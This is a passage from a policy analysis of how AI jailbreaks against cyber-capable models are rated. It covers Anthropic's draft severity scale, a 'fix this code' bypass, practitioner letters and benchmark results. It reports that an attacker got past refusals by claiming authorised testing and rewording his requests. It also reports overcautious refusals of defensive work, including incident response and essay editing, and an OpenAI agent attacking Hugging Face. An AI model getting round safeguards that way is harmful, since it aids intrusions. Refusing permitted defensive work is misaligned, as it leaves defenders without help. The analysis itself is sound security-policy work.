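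Failures are also hard to rank under the promise standard, because every model fails sometimes. MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them did worse under attack than in their ordinary safety tests. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt.

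But a prompt that exists in theory may be very expensive to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, measures that expense. Its testers needed only $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field they tried, and $24 for cybersecurity alone. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. A developer can use these prices to judge how strong its safeguards are. A government deciding whether to withdraw a model also needs to know what an attacker would gain from the jailbreak.

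### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is based on the gain standard and rates a bypass on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, give the same result | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
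| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is how much hacking skill a bypass gives an attacker, and ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A prompt that takes a specialist weeks to get right but then produces expert exploits would score high for gain and low for ease. Gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a bypassed model reports 100 flaws but only five are real, and it takes an expert to tell which, the gain is smaller because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

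Gain scores run up to 4. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give an idea of what the top might look like. They were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the basic building blocks of an exploit and then combine those into a complete attack.

An assessor works through the scale in this order:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the bypass CJS-0, or "informational".
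2. Otherwise score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a level, from CJS-1 (low) through CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical).
4. Raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger. Nobody may lower it.

Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise a bypass's severity level. The bypass may have produced one very dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that fixing it will take a long time. Or it may be much worse when combined with another open finding.

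Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the company's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A standard tutorial example of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form, is CJS-0. Anthropic says it will start adding preliminary protections against the most severe bypasses, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

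### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging component that many Java programs use. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021. Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a patch in December.

On Anthropic's scale, a bypass that made a model find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would be severe. The same bypass would be CJS-0 today because the baseline *A₀*, what attackers can already do with free tools, now includes finding the flaw.

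The promise standard would treat these two cases as the same failure, and in a sense the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) would too. CVSS is the usual scale for software flaws, and it gives Log4Shell the maximum score of 10. The score describes what an attacker can do to an unpatched machine, and a company that still runs an old version of Log4j is as exposed as ever. A CJS level, however, covers only what the bypass adds to what an attacker can already do. Fixing the bypass today would not protect that company, because an attacker could find the flaw with a scanner.

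### Scoring Amazon's technique

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, provides the evidence for the first axis, capability gain. Those models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. Amazon's technique therefore scores zero on this axis, so scoring stops there and the technique is rated CJS-0.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important of these models because it is open source, as Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out. An attacker can run it without anyone watching, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor and ban users of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

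The evidence that models can demonstrate the exploit is stronger than the evidence that they can find the vulnerabilities, which is often the harder task. Anthropic lists eight models that could demonstrate the exploit but names only three that could find the vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber credits Claude Haiku 4.5 with both, although Anthropic lists it only among the models that could demonstrate the exploit.

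A score of zero also fits the results in Amazon's report better than it fits the technique, because the flaws in the report may just have been easy to find. If the same wording also made Fable 5 reveal flaws that no other model could find, the gain would be above zero and the other three axes would count:

- **Breadth** would be above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities.
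- **Ease of weaponisation** would be mixed. The prompt took little skill, but the researchers needed several stages of manual work to turn the output into test scripts.
- **Discoverability** would be close to the maximum. Techzine says the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", and press coverage has since made the idea public.

The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gain is zero or slightly above zero. Tests on harder flaws would settle that, but nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published even a replication of the company's original comparison. Anthropic's announcement leaves out the prompts and the number of attempts. Techzine agreed that the bypass was "minor" at most, but acknowledged knowing very little about the details.

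Anthropic still added a classifier to block the technique, although the gain standard gives little reason to do so if the company's tests are right. The promise standard does give a reason, and the government appeared to be using that standard when it controlled whether Fable 5 could return.

### Developers who grade themselves

A developer has an interest in a low severity score. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he says that in his experience developers listen to reports of bypasses but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

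The rule against lowering a level gives only limited protection because it applies after the company has added up the total. The company makes the most important judgement earlier, when it decides whether the gain is zero. Anthropic's draft is also unclear about whether an assessor may raise the level of a bypass if its assessment stopped at zero.

Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring system for vulnerabilities. It would prefer an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, to take over the scale. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The project's founding members include Resilient Cyber's writer and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence without ending it.

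A written scale at least narrows the argument. An outsider who thinks Anthropic has scored the gain too low can point to a flaw that Fable 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. Doing so still requires access to the evidence and a tester independent enough for others to believe.

Judging severity also requires knowing which figures come from the developer. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and did not say that CAISI had confirmed this figure, but Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified it.

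### A baseline that rises

Under the gain standard, a bypass becomes less severe as freely available tools improve, even though attackers can then do more. Suppose an attacker can complete 40 of 100 attack tasks with those tools and 70 with a bypassed model, so the bypass adds 30. If the free tools also reach 70 a year later, the bypass adds nothing, but the attacker can now complete 30 more tasks without the bypass.

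This is a fair warning against reading CJS levels as a measure of overall danger. It is a weaker objection to the scale itself, because attackers could still do all 70 of those tasks after a bypass that adds nothing was fixed. A government that wants to know how dangerous attackers have become has to track *A₀* separately.

Deciding what belongs in the baseline is harder. Anthropic counts "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include other companies' protected models. Suppose only two models can build a certain exploit, both have safeguards, and one technique gets past both. If each developer counts the other's model as an existing tool, both will score the gain as zero, even though attackers have gained a capability they didn't have before. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* avoids this result with a different formula, which gives a bypass a higher score when it works on more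 companies' models. Developers could also avoid it by excluding from the baseline anything attackers can reach only through a bypass.

### What a narrow bypass may reveal

Amazon's technique showed that Fable 5's safeguards reacted more to the wording of a request than to the work it called for. A developer who looks only at the flaws in the report could miss how far that weakness extends, so it is worth testing the safeguards on other requests even if the reported flaws are minor.

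The scale partly addresses this. Testers score higher on the breadth axis if they show that a technique works elsewhere, and an assessor can raise the level when a bypass exploits a basic property of the model. If Moussouris is right that a model has to recognise flaws to repair them, Amazon's technique is a good candidate for that rule. But if the gain on the reported examples is zero, the scoring stops before anyone considers breadth. It would be better to try the technique on difficult tasks first, and to give a zero only if it adds nothing there either.

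### Adding up ordinal scores

The scores on each axis are ordinal: they rank bypasses but don't measure how far apart they are. A gain of 4 is worse than a gain of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding the scores can make very different bypasses look alike. A bypass that scores 4 for gain and 1 on each of the other three axes totals 7, and so does one that scores 1 for gain and 2 on each of the others.

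There is a way to justify the addition. Suppose each extra point, on any axis, doubled the risk. Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* would then correspond to a risk proportional to

2ᵃ × 2ᵇ × 2ᶜ × 2ᵈ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁺ᵈ,

so adding the scores would amount to multiplying the risks. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as logarithmic "in spirit". It also explains why zero gain needs a rule of its own. Without any gain there is no added risk, however easy the technique is to use, but a zero in the sum would simply leave the other three scores standing.

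Nobody has shown that a point is worth the same on every axis, and its value probably depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service, the kind of user the Commerce Department feared, can prompt skillfully and search for months, so the difficulties that lower a bypass's scores for ease and discoverability would hardly slow it down. In its hands, the bypass with a gain of 4 is far more dangerous than the one with a gain of 1, although their totals are equal.

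CVSS has moved away from simple arithmetic. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* shows how version 4 sorts combinations of answers into ordered groups. For harm to connected systems, for example, any combination that includes a threat to human safety goes in the most severe group. Anthropic's partners could rank combinations of gain, breadth, ease and discoverability in the same way.

Resilient Cyber is more concerned about how people use the scores. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS score, which ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure that considers such circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber wants jailbreak scores to reflect context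 too, because bypassing a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than bypassing a model that can change a company's live systems.

That matters a great deal when an attacker turns a company's own AI agent against it. It matters less for Fable 5, where the feared attacker has an ordinary account and wants help breaking into someone else's computers. The more important omission there is evidence of use. The four axes measure how easily attackers could use a technique, not whether they are doing so. Proof that a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's bypass, as the government reportedly suspected, would therefore not by itself change the score.

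### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware notes the resemblance in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in creating the framework.

The Forum's framework has the same four axes under slightly different names, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scores are defined more concretely than "many" or "few". For example, a bypass gets the top score for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the final rating, which should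 prevent some of the odd results of simply adding the scores. The Forum says that a bypass with zero gain may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies.

A bypass gets the top score for gain if it makes a model about as capable at attack as it would be without safeguards. But a bypass that fully unlocks a weak model might still give attackers nothing new, so it would fit the descriptions of both the highest and lowest scores.

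The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework until then. With the framework's release, several competing developers now back the gain standard. No government appears to have adopted either scale by December 2026, so officials can still judge the next bypass by the promise standard.

### The HackerOne programme

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws, so that researchers could submit cyber bypasses of Fable 5. Anthropic had excluded jailbreaks from its general bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepted jailbreaks but was aimed at universal ones, so Amazon's technique would probably not have qualified.

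In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the Spanish security specialist Chema Alonso welcomes the change and notes that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks. He also expects the scale to improve research, because many papers test jailbreaks only against lists of forbidden prompts, which reveals little about their real impact.

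HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in an earlier public contest over eight days in February 2025, trying to get forbidden answers about chemical, biological and nuclear topics. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. Neither Anthropic nor HackerOne appears to have published results from the Fable 5 programme by December 2026. A list of the bypasses received, with the score on each axis and the reason for it, would let outsiders check how often Anthropic scores the gain as zero.

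## What security practitioners think

### The open letter of 14 June

Within two days of the June directive, security practitioners asked the government to lift the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works for the security company Corridor, organised their open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

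The list of signatories grew quickly. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reports more than 40 names on the Sunday evening, SC Media later counted 126, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports nearly 150 on 16 June. SC Media's count included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Among the signatories were Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos; Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the code-testing company Veracode; Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer; and Moussouris.

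The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but denied that they are "uniquely good". They said Amazon's bypass had only let Fable 5 review code for security, which they did not consider an offensive capability. They thought GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably had better unpublished models. They also called Fable 5's safeguards so aggressive that security people had joked about them on launch day.

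They also made four requests about future regulation, which Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* and SC Media summarise. They asked the government to base its rules on scientific evidence, with advice from industry and academia, and to make them through a democratic process. They also asked it to enforce the rules openly, give developers time to fix problems, and restrict models only as far as public safety requires.

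The letter is good evidence that many senior security people opposed the directive, but weak evidence about the bypass. According to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. AI Village, which runs public events where people attack AI models, helped draft the letter, and its own statement, *On Fable and Export Controls*, relies on Anthropic's account of what Amazon found. The signatories were also self-selected, and nobody counted the people who declined to sign. Many signatories sell security products or depend on AI models for their work, so they had something to lose from the controls, though that work also gives them a good idea of what these models can do.

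Some critics of the directive also disliked the letter. SC Media reports that Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after earlier presenting them as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. He also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

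The letter's signatories said the government had taken "the best models away from defenders", but also that other models could do the same work, and these claims are in tension. Joshua Saxe, a signatory and chief technology officer of Abundant Security, made a more defensible claim in a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. He called Mythos almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs but an "incremental advance" over others. If the advance is small, however, losing Mythos does defenders little harm, just as attackers would gain little from getting it. The directive could have done great harm to defence only if the models offered something other models did not.

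### Whether other models can do the same work

Anthropic's own comparison supports the signatories on the tasks in Amazon's report. The claim that other models match Mythos in general is harder to support, and Stamos did not quite make it. He told Axios that Fable 5 could write proofs of concept, but that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn them into fully autonomous attacks.

In July, UK AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed models on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse-engineering programs, the Chinese model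 GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

This fits the signatories' phrase "only months behind". But the closed models in these comparisons all came out before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

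Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against the leading US models. They used The Last Ones and a test called ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

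| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited to run any code the attacker wants | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

The open-weight models were far behind at building exploits, the skill officials said they feared. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest US models did so six or seven times. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, but Kimi K3 helped with attacks without such a change. The 44-percentage-point gap on ExploitBench is therefore a rough measure of what attackers could have gained in July from a bypass that completely disabled a leading model's safeguards. Nothing public suggests that Amazon's technique came close to doing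 this.

The Decoder offers an explanation based on a US official's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so a collection of those answers would contain little about building exploits. If this happened, blocking slowed the spread of attack skill to open-weight models as well as to Anthropic's own users, which is a point against critics of safeguards. But the accusation is unproven, and US developers may simply have trained their models more heavily on exploitation.

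Bruce Schneier, a security writer, thinks such comparisons of models overlook the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and directs its work. He says in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. That would weaken any case for restricting Mythos based on its ability to find vulnerabilities. It is weaker evidence about exploits, where the joint test found the widest gap.

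Open-weight models have improved since July. In the private environments that Heldt and colleagues used, GLM-5.3 attacked about as well as Claude Opus 5. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. Nobody appears to have published a test showing that an open-weight model has matched either. The signatories were probably right in June about ordinary code review but too confident about exploitation.

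### Attackers who use models without safeguards

Many practitioners argue that safeguards mostly hinder defenders, because attackers can choose models that have none. The technology company WWT makes this argument in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, and adds that researchers have removed the safety training from mainstream open-weight models in minutes. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. For example, a bank's security team may be allowed to use only two or three approved products.

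Some attackers nevertheless use protected models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS studied his working files. He was not especially skilled, and often gave Claude only a vague instruction and let it research the target, write the exploit and collect the data. He told the models he was doing an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and got what he wanted.

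Uren believes the same attacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer, and concludes that strict safeguards would achieve little. But his example can also support strict safeguards. The attacker used closed models even though open-weight ones existed, perhaps because the closed ones were better or easier to set up. The much stricter classifiers on Fable 5 would probably have interrupted him, and not every attacker of his ability would have found a good substitute.

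Jaya Baloo, head of security at Aisle, opposes restrictions, but in the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* she set out the best case for them. Foreign intelligence services already have expert hackers, she said, so the worry is that a capable model lets many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Access controls won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can make attacks harder and delay them.

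Restrictions do little against a skilled attacker who can run and modify an open-weight model, but they do more against one who depends on a commercial product, so the claim that they hinder only defenders is overstated. The number of attackers in each group is unknown, and the second group shrinks as open-weight models become easier to use.

### Saxe's case for wide access

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same tool, because defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they release it.

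Saxe also argues that defenders are losing and so have a stronger motive than attackers to adopt AI quickly. A skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, as companies learn when they pay for a penetration test, so it has little reason to change its methods. As support, he cites social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving access. AI has been able to help with it for several years, but attackers have not transformed their operations.

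He concludes that developers should make advanced cyber skills widely available in closed models, monitor their use, and respond quickly to abuse. Attackers would mostly avoid those models for fear of being caught, which would leave defenders with the better tools.

The weak point is the speed of adoption, which Saxe himself says is decisive. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone has written, tested and installed a patch. Baloo agrees that defenders should gain more in the long run but thinks attackers have the momentum now. She mentions the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who planned to take a month off from reviewing vulnerability reports because AI had produced so many. A volunteer who receives 50 reports has to find out which are real before fixing anything, whereas an attacker who finds one flaw in curl can start work on it at once.

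Saxe's argument about motives also applies best to elite teams. The hacker in Addis Ababa could not have used traditional means to break into whichever company he chose, and AI apparently helped him a great deal. The history of social engineering is not much of a guide either, because when Saxe wrote in July, models had been able to build difficult exploits unaided for only a few months.

He would go further and have US companies release stronger open-weight models. He admits that this would help attackers work unseen, but he thinks the alternative is worse, because companies in democracies could come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. His worry about supply chains is reasonable, but his proposal undercuts his earlier argument that defenders keep an advantage in closed models because attackers fear the monitoring, since no one can monitor a model that people run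 on their own machines.

### Earlier controls on intrusion software and encryption

Several critics say the government has made this mistake before. The first precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", programs that get around a computer's protections to take data or change how it runs. They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

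The controls covered tools for creating, delivering and directing such software, and the technology for developing it. Security researchers also need that technology. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence to send the company a working exploit as proof. Baloo recalls having to explain to governments that vulnerability research is defensive work. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

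In June, as with the Wassenaar rule, officials defined what they wanted to control by technique or product, and their controls also affected people who were repairing software. The Wassenaar members corrected their rule by describing the defensive uses, which suggests that a bad control can be improved without being abandoned. Researchers could criticise the published Wassenaar text line by line, whereas in June the government sent one company a letter that did not describe the technical problem.

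The second precedent is encryption. Baloo says US export restrictions on it mainly delayed defenders. For much of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only versions with short keys, often of 40 bits. A computer that tried a million keys per second could test all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in under 13 days. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long.

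Moussouris has used this precedent to criticize the June directive. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her joke about printing "fix this code" on a 1990s-style T-shirt and declaring the shirt a munition. The comparison fits in one respect. Some software companies shipped one weak version to everybody because that was simpler than keeping a separate version for Americans, and Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not tell who was a foreign national.

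Encryption differs in two important ways. It mostly protects people, and although criminals can hide behind it, it does not break into computers as an exploit does. The mathematics of strong encryption was also public by the 1990s, so a competent programmer in any country could implement it, while very few companies can train a model like Mythos 5. A control on such a model can therefore delay its spread. Once an equally good open-weight model exists, that second difference largely disappears and the comparison with encryption becomes much stronger.

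### Practitioners who accept some limits

Critics of the directive did not necessarily oppose all limits. William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, did not sign the letter. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the government's reaction suggested the worries about bypasses were real, but that cutting off access so abruptly created "chaos". AI Village wrote that states have a right to regulate their companies and technologies, and that it understood Lutnick's concern that determined attackers can get past safeguards. But it objected that this is true of every language model, so nobody could consistently apply a standard of perfect resistance.

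Others defend safeguards in principle. Jeff Crume of IBM says in the company's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* that responsible developers will install them and others won't, and that a single bad actor is enough to get around them, but he still considers them worth having. WWT says refusals exist because of what an unrestricted model can do in an attack, and directs its criticism at blanket refusals.

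On 27 August more than 100 technology and financial companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a joint letter on AI-enabled attacks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, they asked leading AI companies to give access, money and training to the people who defend critical infrastructure, and urged organisations to fix weaknesses in their own software. Several signatories sell the models they were recommending. Their position supports helping the most important defenders first and is compatible with vetted access, but the Inquirer does not report that they asked developers to keep other users out.

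No security practitioner appears to have publicly defended the directive itself. That is weaker evidence of a consensus against it than it seems, because reporters mostly interviewed the letter's signatories, and the government's own cyber defence staff could hardly comment. The arguments in its favour came from outside the field. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the legal case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

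Another defence thezvi considers is that even if Amazon's demonstration was harmless, a dangerous model that has got past its safeguards may do something worse next. He says he would normally find this persuasive, and he believes the government needs the power to have a model taken offline in an emergency. He rejects the argument here because he thinks Fable 5 never got past its safeguards and only repaired code, as Anthropic intended.

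### Refusals in daily work

Many practitioners care less about the June directive than about models that refuse to help them. David Bianco, of Cisco's threat research group Talos, calls this the "safety penalty". In *The safety penalty* (2026), he describes an analyst who asks a model to untangle disguised malware or explain a working exploit. If the model refuses, the analyst has to do the work by hand, perhaps while an attack is under way. Bianco used to think the best models were good enough to justify the trouble, but he says their safeguards have since tightened and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

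His main example is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked in July during a test. The company's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so the company turned to GLM-5.2. Bianco says the switch delayed its response. Schneier writes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models were unavailable for this work. teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue, who concluded that all defenders need stronger models without restrictions, "especially open ones".

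Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so he had a commercial reason to say so. The incident is still hard to dismiss, because investigating a break-in is among the most clearly defensive kinds of security work. Anthropic's Defense Access tier might have prevented the problem, but it wasn't available until October, and it helps only those who have applied before an attack begins.

Smaller teams have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker for security problems. Schneier says Fable 5 would not even edit his essay on the Hugging Face attack and passed it to a weaker model.

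Vetted access has also drawn complaints. Some approved users of Daybreak Blue lost their access and had to verify themselves again. OpenAI apologised and called this its own error, but told those affected that it would judge them under its current requirements and that reapplying did not guarantee it would restore their access. A researcher who had planned a month's work around the model could lose access to it through no fault of their own.

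Some practitioners have responded by moving to open-weight models. Stamos told The Verge, as thezvi quotes him, that after the June directive companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. Uren writes that vulnerability researchers are getting better results from open-weight models, even though these models are less capable than the leading ones. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse requests, and to keep a second model ready or use one that doesn't refuse.

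Nobody seems to have counted how many teams have switched, and refusals are not the only possible reason to switch. GLM-5.2 was cheaper in AISI's tests, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, on tasks that both solved every time. Teams can also keep customer data on their own machines by running an open-weight model there. Still, a safeguard meant to keep dangerous skills from foreign adversaries may unintentionally lead American defenders to rely on Chinese models, whose training they cannot inspect.

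There also appears to be no survey with a stated sample that asks security practitioners about removing capabilities or about outside review. The complaints show what goes wrong but not how often. Bianco gives no refusal rate, and people whose requests went through had little reason to write about it. A useful survey would sample practitioners by job, because a penetration tester and a programmer who fixes reported flaws meet different safeguards. It would also ask them to look up their last 20 security requests, since people remember refusals better than answers.

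### Removal and review

Practitioners who have spoken publicly agree most about removing dangerous capabilities. Moussouris, Baloo and Schneier all think developers cannot do this without making models worse at defence. Baloo says the same skill is used for exploit development, repair and incident response, and Schneier sees no way to enable defence without also enabling attack. Axios reported in June that many practitioners feared developers would strip defensive skills out of their models to avoid punishment.

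They base this on experience with security work, and none cites an experiment on a retrained model. Their agreement clearly covers reading code, finding flaws and testing repairs, but it may not extend to complete attacks, which Stamos was careful to say Fable 5 could not carry out. The signatories of his letter cited Anthropic's protections against offensive use as a point in Fable 5's favour, and Saxe wants developers to monitor for abuse. Schneier, by contrast, considers every attempt at control futile, including limits on users and blocks on certain requests. A developer who removed only the ability to run whole attacks unaided would probably meet much less resistance than one who removed the ability to find flaws.

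Practitioners want much the same things from the review of restricted models. Stamos told Reuters that regulation needs to be based on evidence, define its terms clearly and treat companies alike, and that the government had met none of these standards. AI Village wants technically grounded decisions that draw on people who work in AI and security. Wright asks for transparency and clear principles. Even thezvi, who calls the whole affair stupid, proposes settling it by testing Amazon's technique on real flaws that weaker models cannot exploit.

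The request for published evidence conflicts with ordinary security practice, in which researchers do not publicize a flaw until someone has fixed it. The signatories did not say how to resolve this conflict, though publishing a summary that gives the success rates but omits the prompts would mostly resolve it.

Finding qualified reviewers may be difficult too. The executive order of 2 June provides for a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which Axios expected to handle reports of bypasses. But Axios questioned how much cybersecurity talent the administration still had after several people had left the White House and the country's main cyber agency had been sidelined.

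Baloo suggests the Vulnerabilities Equities Process as a precedent for the decision itself. When a US agency discovers a flaw that others don't know about, officials use this process to weigh the value of withholding it for intelligence work against the harm if an adversary finds it too. For a model, they would ask whether it helps defenders more than attackers overall. That is a better question than whether the model could help an attacker, since almost any security tool could. But officials hold these discussions largely in secret, so copying the process unchanged would not give practitioners the evidence they want.

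The signatories' request for time to remedy specified only "appropriate time". Researchers who report a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker 90 days before they publish. People close to Anthropic say the government gave it 90 minutes. Ninety days would be far too long for a serious bypass of a hosted model, because anyone with an account could use the bypass in the meantime and the developer can change its safeguards without waiting for customers to install anything. Anthropic had a new classifier in place after 18 days. How much time is appropriate depends on how dangerous the bypass is, which the government had not shown.
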